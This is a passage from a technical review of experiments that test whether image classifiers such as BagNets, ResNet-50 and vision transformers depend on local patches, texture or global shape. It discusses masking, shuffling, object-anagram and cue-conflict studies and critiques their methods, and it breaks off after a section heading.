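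Beaks fit the idea of discriminative parts well. Fingers against a green background are just as discriminative for a fish class in this dataset, since few other classes show them, but they are not part of the fish. Zhou and colleagues' examples of dog faces and sofas therefore match only some of the patches in a successful vocabulary. A patch can also be ambiguous when the whole picture is not. BagNet-33 classified a photograph of a cleaver as "granny smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like those of green apples, though VGG-16 also misclassified the photograph.

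### Similar scores and similar errors

To test whether these shared mistakes arise because ordinary networks work like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge first compared logits. The correlation with VGG-16's logits was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. They call this only a first hint, since it does not examine how the networks compute their logits. Networks trained on the same labels should give high logits to the correct class and to similar classes even if they work differently, so the 0.88 would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

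BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks also tend to have low top-5 accuracy on the same classes. This is fairly weak evidence that they classify images in similar ways, because two networks can have the same error rate on cleavers but misclassify different photographs of them.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a stricter comparison, picture by picture. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time will agree on whether a picture is easy in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases by chance alone. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

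$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two classifiers agreed on 84% of the pictures, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. Even perfect consistency would not settle the matter, though. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. On their account, similar errors are necessary for two classifiers to share a strategy, but not sufficient.

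The pictures also account for much of the agreement. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different classifiers, including BagNet-33, a vision transformer and a 152-layer ResNet. On 46.0% of the ImageNet validation pictures, at least ten of the eleven were right, and on 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. On the remaining 42.5%, error consistency was much lower, and close to zero for many pairs. Some decline is expected after removing the pictures on which nearly all the classifiers agree. But the result suggests that BagNet-33 and VGG-16 could share many errors simply because some photographs, such as those that contain several objects, are hard for any classifier.

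Brendel and Bethge tested more directly whether the same regions of a picture matter to both kinds of network. They used the BagNet heatmaps to choose 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, and masked them before passing the picture to an ordinary network. They then recorded how much probability the network still assigned to its original top class. For comparison, they also chose squares with four methods that calculate importance from the tested network itself. The table shows the most effective of these, DeepLIFT, beside BagNet-17.

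| Tested network | Remaining probability, squares chosen by DeepLIFT | Remaining probability, squares chosen by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |

Covering the squares chosen by BagNet heatmaps lowered each network's probability more than covering squares chosen by methods with full access to that network. This is strong evidence that ordinary networks rely on the regions where BagNets find strong local evidence, but it doesn't show how they use those regions. Covering a dog's eye removes the eye as a separate piece of evidence and also disrupts the arrangement of the face, so the probability would fall whichever of the two the network used. The deeper networks also kept more probability than VGG-16. With the squares chosen by BagNet-17, ResNet-50 kept about 1.7 times as much as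 VGG-16, and ResNet-152 about 2.5 times as much. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships.

### The additivity test

Masking can also show how a network combines evidence from separate regions. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of a class for picture $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to a different region, such as masking a square. If the regions contribute independently, then

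$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big).$$

The left side is the drop in the logit when all the changes are made together. The right side is the sum of the drops when each change is made alone. For a BagNet, the two sides are equal as long as the regions are further apart than the width of its patches. An invented example with two parts of a bicycle shows how the two sides might differ for other networks.

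| How the network combines the parts | Drop with wheel masked | Drop with frame masked | Sum of separate drops | Drop with both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their evidence | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Both parts are necessary | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the picture, by replacing each one with its average colour. They calculated the correlation between the two sides of the equation, then repeated this with squares of different sizes, which also changed the gaps between masked squares. In VGG-16 they found few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

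This result is striking for VGG-16, because its receptive fields are 212 pixels wide and its fully connected layers could combine distant parts in almost any way. However, the test relies on correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If a network needed both parts in every picture, as in the last row of the table, the sum of the separate drops would always be twice the joint drop, so the correlation would be perfect even though the network was far from additive. A real network is unlikely to be so regular, but a high correlation is compatible with considerable redundancy or dependence between parts.

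The test also doesn't move any part of the picture, so a network that adds up its evidence but gives a wheel more weight at the bottom of the picture would pass. Brendel and Bethge support order invariance with separate evidence, mainly that VGG-16 still recognises most pictures after a procedure scrambles them into textures.

The closest thing to an additivity test on newer networks comes from Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. They measured interactions between pairs of patches in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and several ResNets, and in five transformers, including the widely used ViT and Swin. Let $v(S)$ be the network's score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. The interaction between patches $i$ and $j$ is

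$$\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is how much more patch $i$ adds to the score when patch $j$ is present. In an additive network it is zero. When $S$ contains all the other patches, this is Brendel and Bethge's test for just two masked regions, apart from the sign.

In all these networks, interactions were strong when fewer than about a tenth of the other patches were visible, weak when about half were visible, and strong again when more than nine tenths were. *MogaNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar pattern for the transformer DeiT and for SLaK, a convolutional network with filters 51 positions wide. So in nearly complete pictures, the value of a patch in these networks depends on other patches.

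It is harder to tell how much the network depends on interactions between patches. Deng and colleagues divide each network's interactions by that network's own average, so a network with tiny interactions can produce the same curve as one with very large ones. Their average also includes neighbouring patches, which may interact even in a BagNet if a single receptive field covers both. They suggest the log-odds of the correct class as a possible score, but these depend on the logits of all the other classes, so even a perfectly linear bag of visual words would show some interactions.

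### Do ordinary networks label patches too?

An ordinary network might still classify patches much as a BagNet does, though its design doesn't force it to. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) argues for this. It trains standard networks to assign each patch the label of the picture it came from, and presents heatmaps as evidence that networks with ordinary training learn patch labels implicitly. But a network that can label patches doesn't necessarily label the whole picture by adding them up.

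Karjauv applied the final classifier of a ResNet-50 separately to each position in the last feature map and recorded the top class. In 94.3% of the ImageNet validation images, at least one position on the labelled object gave the correct class. Of all positions on the object, 33.7% gave the correct class, and 33.5% still did after he covered everything outside the object's bounding box. The evidence at each position therefore seems to come almost entirely from the object, though perhaps from the whole object and not just the part at that position.

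Positions outside the object show more clearly that a position is not equivalent to a patch. In a BagNet, covering the object cannot affect positions whose patches lie entirely outside it. Karjauv counted how often at least one background position gave the correct class, with the object visible and with it covered.

| Network | Kind | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% |
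| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| Swin | transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |

In ResNet-50, the background positions depended only slightly on the object. In EfficientNet, more than half of the correct predictions at background positions disappeared when the object was removed, so much of the evidence that seemed local had come from elsewhere in the picture. Deep networks for face recognition behave similarly. According to *FAME* (2026), positions at the top of their last feature map use information from the centre of the face.

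*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a test on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with ordinary supervised training. The test scored each patch by how closely its final features matched the network's summary of the whole picture. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy, but masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced it sharply. The high-scoring patches were mostly background patches that had picked up information about the object from other patches.

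### What suffices and what a network does

BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet while ignoring any spatial arrangement that spans more than 33 pixels. Any explanation of a network's accuracy that treats this wider arrangement as necessary is therefore wrong for the images that BagNet-33 classifies correctly. ResNet-50 may still use the wider arrangement in those images. Even if a dog's fur is enough to identify it, a network could also use the shape of the body, or rely mostly on the shape.

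Brendel and Bethge state their conclusion more strongly in their abstract than in their discussion. In the discussion, they suggest that many networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part". In the abstract, they attribute most of the progress since the older bag-of-features classifiers to better fine-tuning rather than to qualitatively different strategies. The additivity and masking results make the stronger claim plausible for VGG-16. For ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, their measurements are evidence against it, since these networks combined distant parts more than VGG-16 did and depended less on small patches.

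Accuracy cannot distinguish between the two. In *Visual Anagrams*, BagNets score barely above chance at telling apart two objects made from the same pieces, but ImageNet seldom requires this. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), the conference version of the work by Deng and colleagues, changed the training objective so that some networks favoured interactions that need little of the surrounding picture and others favoured interactions that need most of it. Neither kind was clearly better at classification, but the networks that used more of the picture encoded more of its structure and were usually easier to fool with deliberately misleading changes to the input.

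## Experiments that rearrange or degrade images

BagNets are order-invariant by design, except for effects at the seams between rearranged pieces. Ordinary networks are harder to test because their receptive fields overlap. Researchers have tried several methods to address this, and the results depend considerably on the size of the pieces.

### Shuffling features inside AlexNet

Agrawal and colleagues shuffled AlexNet's activations rather than the photographs. In the last convolutional layer, for example, they randomly reordered the 36 positions in the 6 × 6 feature maps, separately for each photograph. All 256 activations from one position moved together, so if a face unit and a fur unit had responded in the same place, they still did after the shuffle. In a separate experiment they used max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each feature map. This reduces 9,216 numbers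 to 256 and removes all information about position.

A linear classifier then had to recognise the twenty object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007 from the altered features. The table gives its mean average precision, in per cent, for each of the five convolutional layers.

| Layer | Features unchanged | Positions shuffled | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
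| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

At the last layer, shuffling lowers performance by 6.1 points and max pooling by only 3.1, even though max pooling removes all information about position. This is probably because a linear classifier on a 6 × 6 map has a separate weight for every unit at every position. When positions are random, the 36 weights for a unit should be equal, but the classifier has to learn this from about 5,000 training pictures. With max pooling, it learns only one weight per unit. This would also explain why max pooling improves the results for layers 3 and 4. The 3.1-point loss is therefore the better estimate of what position adds at the last layer. On ImageNet the loss was smaller still, with accuracy falling from 43.2% to 41.5%.

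These feature maps nevertheless record layout well enough to support object detection, even though whole-image classification hardly depends on it. Agrawal and colleagues also tried max pooling in detection, where a system scores many candidate boxes and should score one that fits a dog closely above one that cuts it in half. Mean average precision fell from 47.6 to 25.4.

This is weaker than order invariance for the photograph itself, because each unit has already responded to the arrangement inside the region that affects it, about 70 pixels wide in AlexNet's last layer, before the shuffle. The table is consistent with this, since shuffling lowers the score by 40% at layer 1, where units respond to edges and colours, but by only 9% at layer 5. Part of that trend may arise because the earlier maps have more positions to shuffle.

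The experiment also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with a new classifier, so it can't show whether those layers use position. Features from the last of these layers reached 74.1 on the same task, and some of the gain over 65.6 could come from combining parts in different places.

### Scrambled textures and stitched fragments

To rearrange the picture itself, Brendel and Bethge turned to a texture-synthesis algorithm by Gatys and colleagues. The algorithm passes a photograph through a network and computes, for each pair of units $k$ and $l$ in a layer,

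$$G_{kl} = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\, f_l(x,y),$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The number is large if the two units respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a second picture until its values of $G_{kl}$ match those of the photograph. The outcome is a picture with roughly the same local features in different locations.

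VGG-16 correctly classified 90.1% of the original photographs and 79.4% of the texturised ones. These must be top-5 figures, since its top-1 accuracy is about 72%. Brendel and Bethge say the scrambling makes many of the pictures much harder for people to recognise. They conclude that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features and not on global shape.

The evidence for VGG-16 is good, though errors roughly doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%. A unit deep in the network can respond to an entire face, so matching its statistics tends to keep faces whole. The test therefore scrambles the arrangement of fairly large pieces. Researchers have not been able to repeat it on ResNets and DenseNets, which matter more today, because the synthesis method does not work for them. Brendel and Bethge describe this failure as well known among practitioners but not yet fully understood.

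In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) assembled new pictures from fragments of real images. They used Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 100 randomly chosen classes.

1. They cut 50 training photographs of each class into segments, at three levels of detail: 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph.
2. They grouped segments that produced similar activations in the network and threw out the stragglers. Each remaining group is a "concept", such as the tyres of police vans.
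3. They ranked the concepts by how often the class score of a photograph would rise if its activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept.
4. They placed examples of the four top concepts at random on a blank image and asked the network for a label. They did this 100 times per class.

The network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for more than half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time. Zebra skin was enough for the network to apply the label "zebra", and players' jerseys were enough for "basketball".

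So the experiment shows only that, for many classes, four fragments in no particular order can be enough. In a large minority of classes the network failed on most of the collages, and we can't tell why from this experiment. The collages removed both the arrangement and the rest of the photograph, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not test the same four fragments in their proper places. The fragments could also be large enough, at a fifteenth of a photograph, to contain a wheel or a head with all its features in order.

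### Shuffled photographs, shown to networks and people

Cutting a photograph into squares and shuffling them is a cruder method, but it works with every network and with human observers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a wider comparison of how removing one kind of information affects networks.

They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bird, airplane and knife. Most were pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. Each picture came in five versions:

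- the original;
- a 3 × 3 shuffle, with squares about 75 pixels wide, meant to remove global shape;
- a 6 × 6 shuffle, with squares about 37 pixels wide, meant to remove local shape as well;
- a smoothed version, made with a filter that blurs fine detail but keeps strong edges, meant to reduce texture;
- a greyscale version.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any picture, for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then picked one of the 16 category names or a button marked "not clear". The networks received the same pictures, and their answer counted as correct only if the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in the right category added up to more than 0.5.

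The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the original images. DeiT and CLIP are vision transformers, and CLIP learned from photographs paired with captions.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
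| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Rearranging nine large squares lowers the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a sixth, while rearranging 36 smaller ones lowers it by nearly three quarters. If the network is a bag of visual words, the words must be well over 37 pixels wide. Words that large would fit the examples Zhou and colleagues gave, dog faces and sofas, better than they would fit the 33-pixel patches of the largest BagNet.

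The high scores on the 3 × 3 shuffle are weaker evidence for order invariance than they look. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy, even though they notice that a picture of a dog is scrambled when they name the dog. Accuracy can stay high when a change shifts the class scores considerably, especially if the pictures are easy and there are only 16 broad categories, because recognising a dog is easier than telling a Lakeland terrier from an Airedale.

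How the networks are scored also affects the results. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category as the answer, ConvNeXt V2 kept 74.8% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, almost as much as people did. The share kept by the standard ResNet-50 rose only to 36.1%.

They also tested a standard ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average class kept 24% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle and 62% after smoothing. The shuffle affected some classes far less than the rest, including corn, zebra, spider's web, stone wall, guacamole and bookstall. In most of these, one small piece of the object looks much like any other, so a bag of small visual words describes the object almost literally.

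Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and not on texture. The claim about texture is harder to accept than the claim about shape, because the two manipulations were not equally strong. By their own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle removed about 82% of an image's shape information, while the smoothing filter removed about 48% of its texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have impaired the networks' performance far more. They acknowledge that no transformation isolates one kind of feature, since each leaves some of what it is meant to remove. They add that brief viewing and a fixed list of answers may not fully reflect human vision.

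### Medical and aerial images

The results for everyday photographs don't carry over to every kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they rescaled each accuracy $A$ to

$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

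which is 1 if the alteration does no harm and 0 if the network is reduced to guessing.

Shuffling lowered accuracy less on medical and aerial images than on everyday photographs. Removing colour had the largest effect on the medical networks, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing reduced accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells, but made little difference on retinas and skin. On the aerial images, smoothing lowered accuracy substantially in all five collections. Removing colour did too, which surprised the researchers. Many of the aerial classes are patterns, such as farmland or housing, with no characteristic outline.

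A ResNet-50 can evidently behave more or less like a bag of small visual words, depending on what the classes require. Starting from weights learned on ImageNet also made the aerial networks slightly more sensitive to shuffling and, in some cases, up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour.

### Why ResNet-50 fails on patches that are enough for a BagNet

BagNet-33 classifies 61.3% of ImageNet images correctly using patches 33 pixels wide. A standard ResNet-50 does badly on images cut into shuffled squares 37 pixels wide, even though these squares are larger than BagNet-33's patches and the network has only 16 categories to choose from.

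Part of the answer is that the comparison is unfair. BagNet-33's score was measured on intact photographs, using overlapping patches that can start almost anywhere. After a 6 × 6 shuffle, a 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel square at only 5 of 37 possible offsets in each direction, so about 98% of all such patches would contain a seam. Many would contain only a sliver of the neighbouring square, but a BagNet's accuracy would surely fall too.

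The seams between shuffled squares lower accuracy a lot on their own. Burgert and colleagues measured this by shuffling a picture, copying the two-pixel-wide strips along the borders between its squares, and pasting only these strips onto the unshuffled original. The resulting picture has the grid lines of a shuffled one, but its parts are still in place. The table compares the accuracy that three networks kept, in per cent.

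| Network | Grid | Grid lines only | Squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 80.9 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 4 × 4 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 × 8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 loses nearly half its accuracy from the lines alone, although no part of the image has moved. Burgert and colleagues stress that shuffling does more damage than the lines. This is true in every row, but for the modern ResNet-50 and the 4 × 4 grid the difference is only about three points. With the lines accounted for, the order of squares 56 pixels wide seems to have almost no effect on that network. The correction is approximate, because the lines also interrupt contours and so remove a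 little shape information. The lines hardly affect ConvNeXt V2, so its collapse on the 8 × 8 shuffle must have another cause.

One possible explanation is that the standard ResNet-50 was never trained on shuffled images. Kim and colleagues measured that much of the influence on its late units comes from a region about 130 pixels wide. In a 6 × 6 shuffle, such a region covers a dozen or so unrelated squares. A unit that normally responds to fur now receives fur mixed with sky, collar and carpet, in combinations that did not occur in training. Each BagNet unit receives at most a 33-pixel-wide region of this mixture.

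The modern training recipe supports this explanation, because it raised the accuracy kept after a 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. The recipe trains for longer and alters the training pictures more heavily. One of the alterations, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the network learns to cope with cut edges and displaced fragments. According to the training details that Burgert and colleagues compiled, convolutional networks trained with CutMix kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, while those trained without it kept 22% to 42%. These networks differ in many other respects, so the pattern is only suggestive. The researchers mention the resemblance between such alterations and their shuffling as a limitation.

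It is also possible that ResNet-50 has learned different features from a BagNet. A BagNet has to learn to classify images from 33-pixel patches, but ResNet-50 can use larger patterns and may never have learned to recognize the small ones well. In that case, its failure would reflect that it relies on arrangement over distances of more than 37 pixels, including in ordinary photographs.

If seams and unfamiliar mixtures explain the failure, ResNet-50 could still classify normal photographs as a bag of words, by adding up local evidence. The improvement from modern training does not settle whether this explanation is right, since the new recipe may have made the network robust to seams, taught it to use small patches that it previously ignored, or both. Either way, the standard ResNet-50 is not strictly order-invariant, because shuffling small squares changes its answers drastically.

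### One set of pieces, two objects

In tests that destroy a picture and count the errors, an error may come from the damage rather than from the new arrangement. A better test would rearrange the pieces into something else that is just as recognisable. A network that depends on arrangement should then switch to the correct new label.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. They scrambled the spatial relations between an object's parts but preserved many of its local edges. From this and related tests, they concluded that the networks can access local features of a contour but apparently not its global shape.

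Baker and Elder followed this up in 2022 with *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*. They cut silhouettes in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. An animal altered this way keeps most of its local outline but no longer has a plausible body. The study's data (Baker, 2022) cover whole, "fragmented" and "Frankenstein" versions. They found that the networks lacked people's sensitivity to the whole shape.

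Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Silhouettes also lack eyes, fur and markings. They therefore test whether a network is sensitive to the layout of an outline, but provide little evidence about its sensitivity to the layout of the parts that Zhou and colleagues had in mind.

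Their own test uses "object anagrams", sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. An image generator makes them by gradually removing noise from a random picture. At each step, it estimates how to make the picture look more like a wolf, then rearranges the pieces and estimates how to make the result look more like an elephant. It moves the second estimate back into the original arrangement and combines it with the first.

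Doshi and colleagues made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score 1 in 81, or 1.2%. A perfectly order-invariant classifier would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both pictures and they show different animals. It could still reach 50% on single pictures by naming one animal in every pair, which is why the score counts pairs.

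They tested 86 networks. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | How it was trained | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | without labels, by matching small crops to larger ones | 61.1% |
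| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | photographs with captions | 77.8% |

The BagNets control for the new local patterns that arise wherever two pieces meet, which a network might use to recognise the animals. If those patterns were enough, BagNets should do well, since their receptive fields can span a seam, but they get at most four of the 72 pairs right.

ResNet-50 gets 12 pairs right, clearly more than a BagNet and far fewer than the best transformers. It therefore does not treat an image purely as a bag of pieces, even pieces 64 pixels wide, but it usually fails to distinguish two arrangements of the same pieces. This agrees with the shuffling experiments, in which the standard ResNet-50 still performed adequately when the shuffled squares were 75 pixels wide but failed when they were 37 pixels wide. Both results suggest that the network is quite sensitive to arrangement within a region the size of a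 dog's face and much less sensitive to it over larger distances.

Doshi and colleagues also compared ResNet-50's internal activations for three kinds of picture pairs: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. Pictures with the same pieces had the most similar activations in every layer, so even in the final layers a wolf resembled the elephant made from its pieces more than it resembled another wolf. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions that scored 77.8%, shared pieces had the most effect on similarity only in the early layers. By the final layers, pictures of the same animal had more similar activations, and sharing pieces made no difference.

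The pictures imitate paintings in black paint on a grey background, so they don't look like ImageNet photographs. Doshi and colleagues argue that this style alone can't explain the low scores, because even networks with poor scores can recognise single anagrams. The number of pairs is small, but a set twenty times as large produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99. The networks see only the central 224 × 224 pixels of each 256 × 256 picture, which trims the outer pieces, so the two pictures of a pair don't contain exactly the same pixels. The near-chance scores of the BagNets suggest that this difference gives networks little help in classifying the pictures.

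People took the same test, seeing each picture for three quarters of a second, and the best networks came close to their score. The highest-scoring networks were all transformers, trained either without labels or with captions. The 86 networks included ConvNeXt and ResNet-50s trained on collections of a billion images, so neither a modernised convolutional design nor much more data was enough to reach the top. General accuracy doesn't explain the differences either. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP version have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, but their Configural Shape Scores differ by 54 points.

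The way a transformer encodes position also affected its score. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each absolute position. Supervised versions that encode the positions of patches relative to each other scored between 39% and 53%, compared with 24% for the standard version. To see where the sensitivity to arrangement comes from, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in a single layer of DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when each patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, most of all in the middle layers. It barely changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range exchange, although its design allows just as much of it.

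## Experiments that set texture against shape

The shuffling experiments suggest how large the pieces of a picture must be for a network to recognise it, but not what the network responds to within each piece. The units that Zhou and colleagues listed for the Lakeland terrier include some that respond to body fur, which is a texture, and some that respond to dog faces, which have a definite shape. If most visual words are like fur, a network should label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

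### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures of this kind. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. The objects came from 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and airplane, and each category had three textures. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no characteristic surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all classified correctly.

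A style-transfer algorithm then combined objects with textures. It imitates the texture as the texture synthesis that Brendel and Bethge used does, but also keeps the activations at each position close to those of the object photograph. The algorithm produced five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

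Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, is

$$\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of pictures labelled with the category of the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number labelled with the category of the texture. All other answers drop out.

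| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three classes. By contrast, when the researchers told another group of people to go by the texture, their answers still showed a substantial shape bias.

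### From a texture preference to a bag of words

Geirhos and colleagues linked this result to BagNets. They reasoned that because small patches are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, a network might add up many local texture features without ever putting together a global shape. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so shuffling such a region changes little. A bag of small visual words should therefore follow the texture in most conflict pictures.

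The reverse inference is much weaker. The outline of a cat's ear is a shape, but it can also be a visual word. A network that added up the evidence from ears, paws and tails, wherever they were, could label the elephant-skinned cat as a cat and have a high shape bias while ignoring how the parts were arranged. Style transfer also changes the surface inside each part. If a face detector responds only to dark eyes on pale fur, elephant skin may stop it from responding, and the network would then classify the image by texture even though it normally relies on faces.

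A preference in a conflict also doesn't show how much a network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs. Suppose a cat's fur adds 6 points to the logit for "cat" and its outline adds 5. In the conflict picture, elephant skin adds 6 points for "elephant" and the outline still adds 5 for "cat", so the network chooses "elephant". If every picture were like this one, shape bias would be zero, although the outline supplies 5 of the 11 points in a normal photograph of a cat. Burgert and colleagues base their experiments, which remove one cue at a time, on this distinction between preference and reliance.

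### Objections to the pictures and the score

Burgert and colleagues also object that the textures are not purely texture. In a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, contours and parts of chairs remain visible, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to scattered legs and backrests. That response would illustrate a bag of parts, but not a preference for surfaces.

Another problem is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A picture of an airplane with a clock texture has bits of clock all over the sky, so a network that pools evidence over positions receives more evidence for the clock. Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background and found that shape bias rose substantially and consistently across 86 networks. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment where they filled silhouettes with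 texture and left the background white.

This weakens the claim about texture more than the claim about a bag of words. If the area a texture covers matters so much, the networks may well be adding up evidence over positions. But a blank background also makes the outline clearer, which would help a network that uses the whole shape.

The human score may overstate people's preference for shape. The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, so unsure participants may have looked for a matching outline. The textures were also hard to identify. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 people, asked to name both the shape and the texture in such pictures, named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. This difficulty may partly explain why people in the original study still chose shapes when told to go by texture.

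Kim and colleagues point out that style transfer does not control the balance between texture and shape. For example, a keyboard with elephant texture is no longer recognisable as a keyboard, nor a bear with clock texture as a bear. They also object to restricting the network's answers to a short list of classes. If its best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not on the list, its answer counts as "cat". The restriction makes little difference for ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 19.4% with all ImageNet classes and 22.2% with the short list.

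Their objection to the ratio itself is more serious. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise only because it has become worse at recognising textures.

### Testing each cue separately

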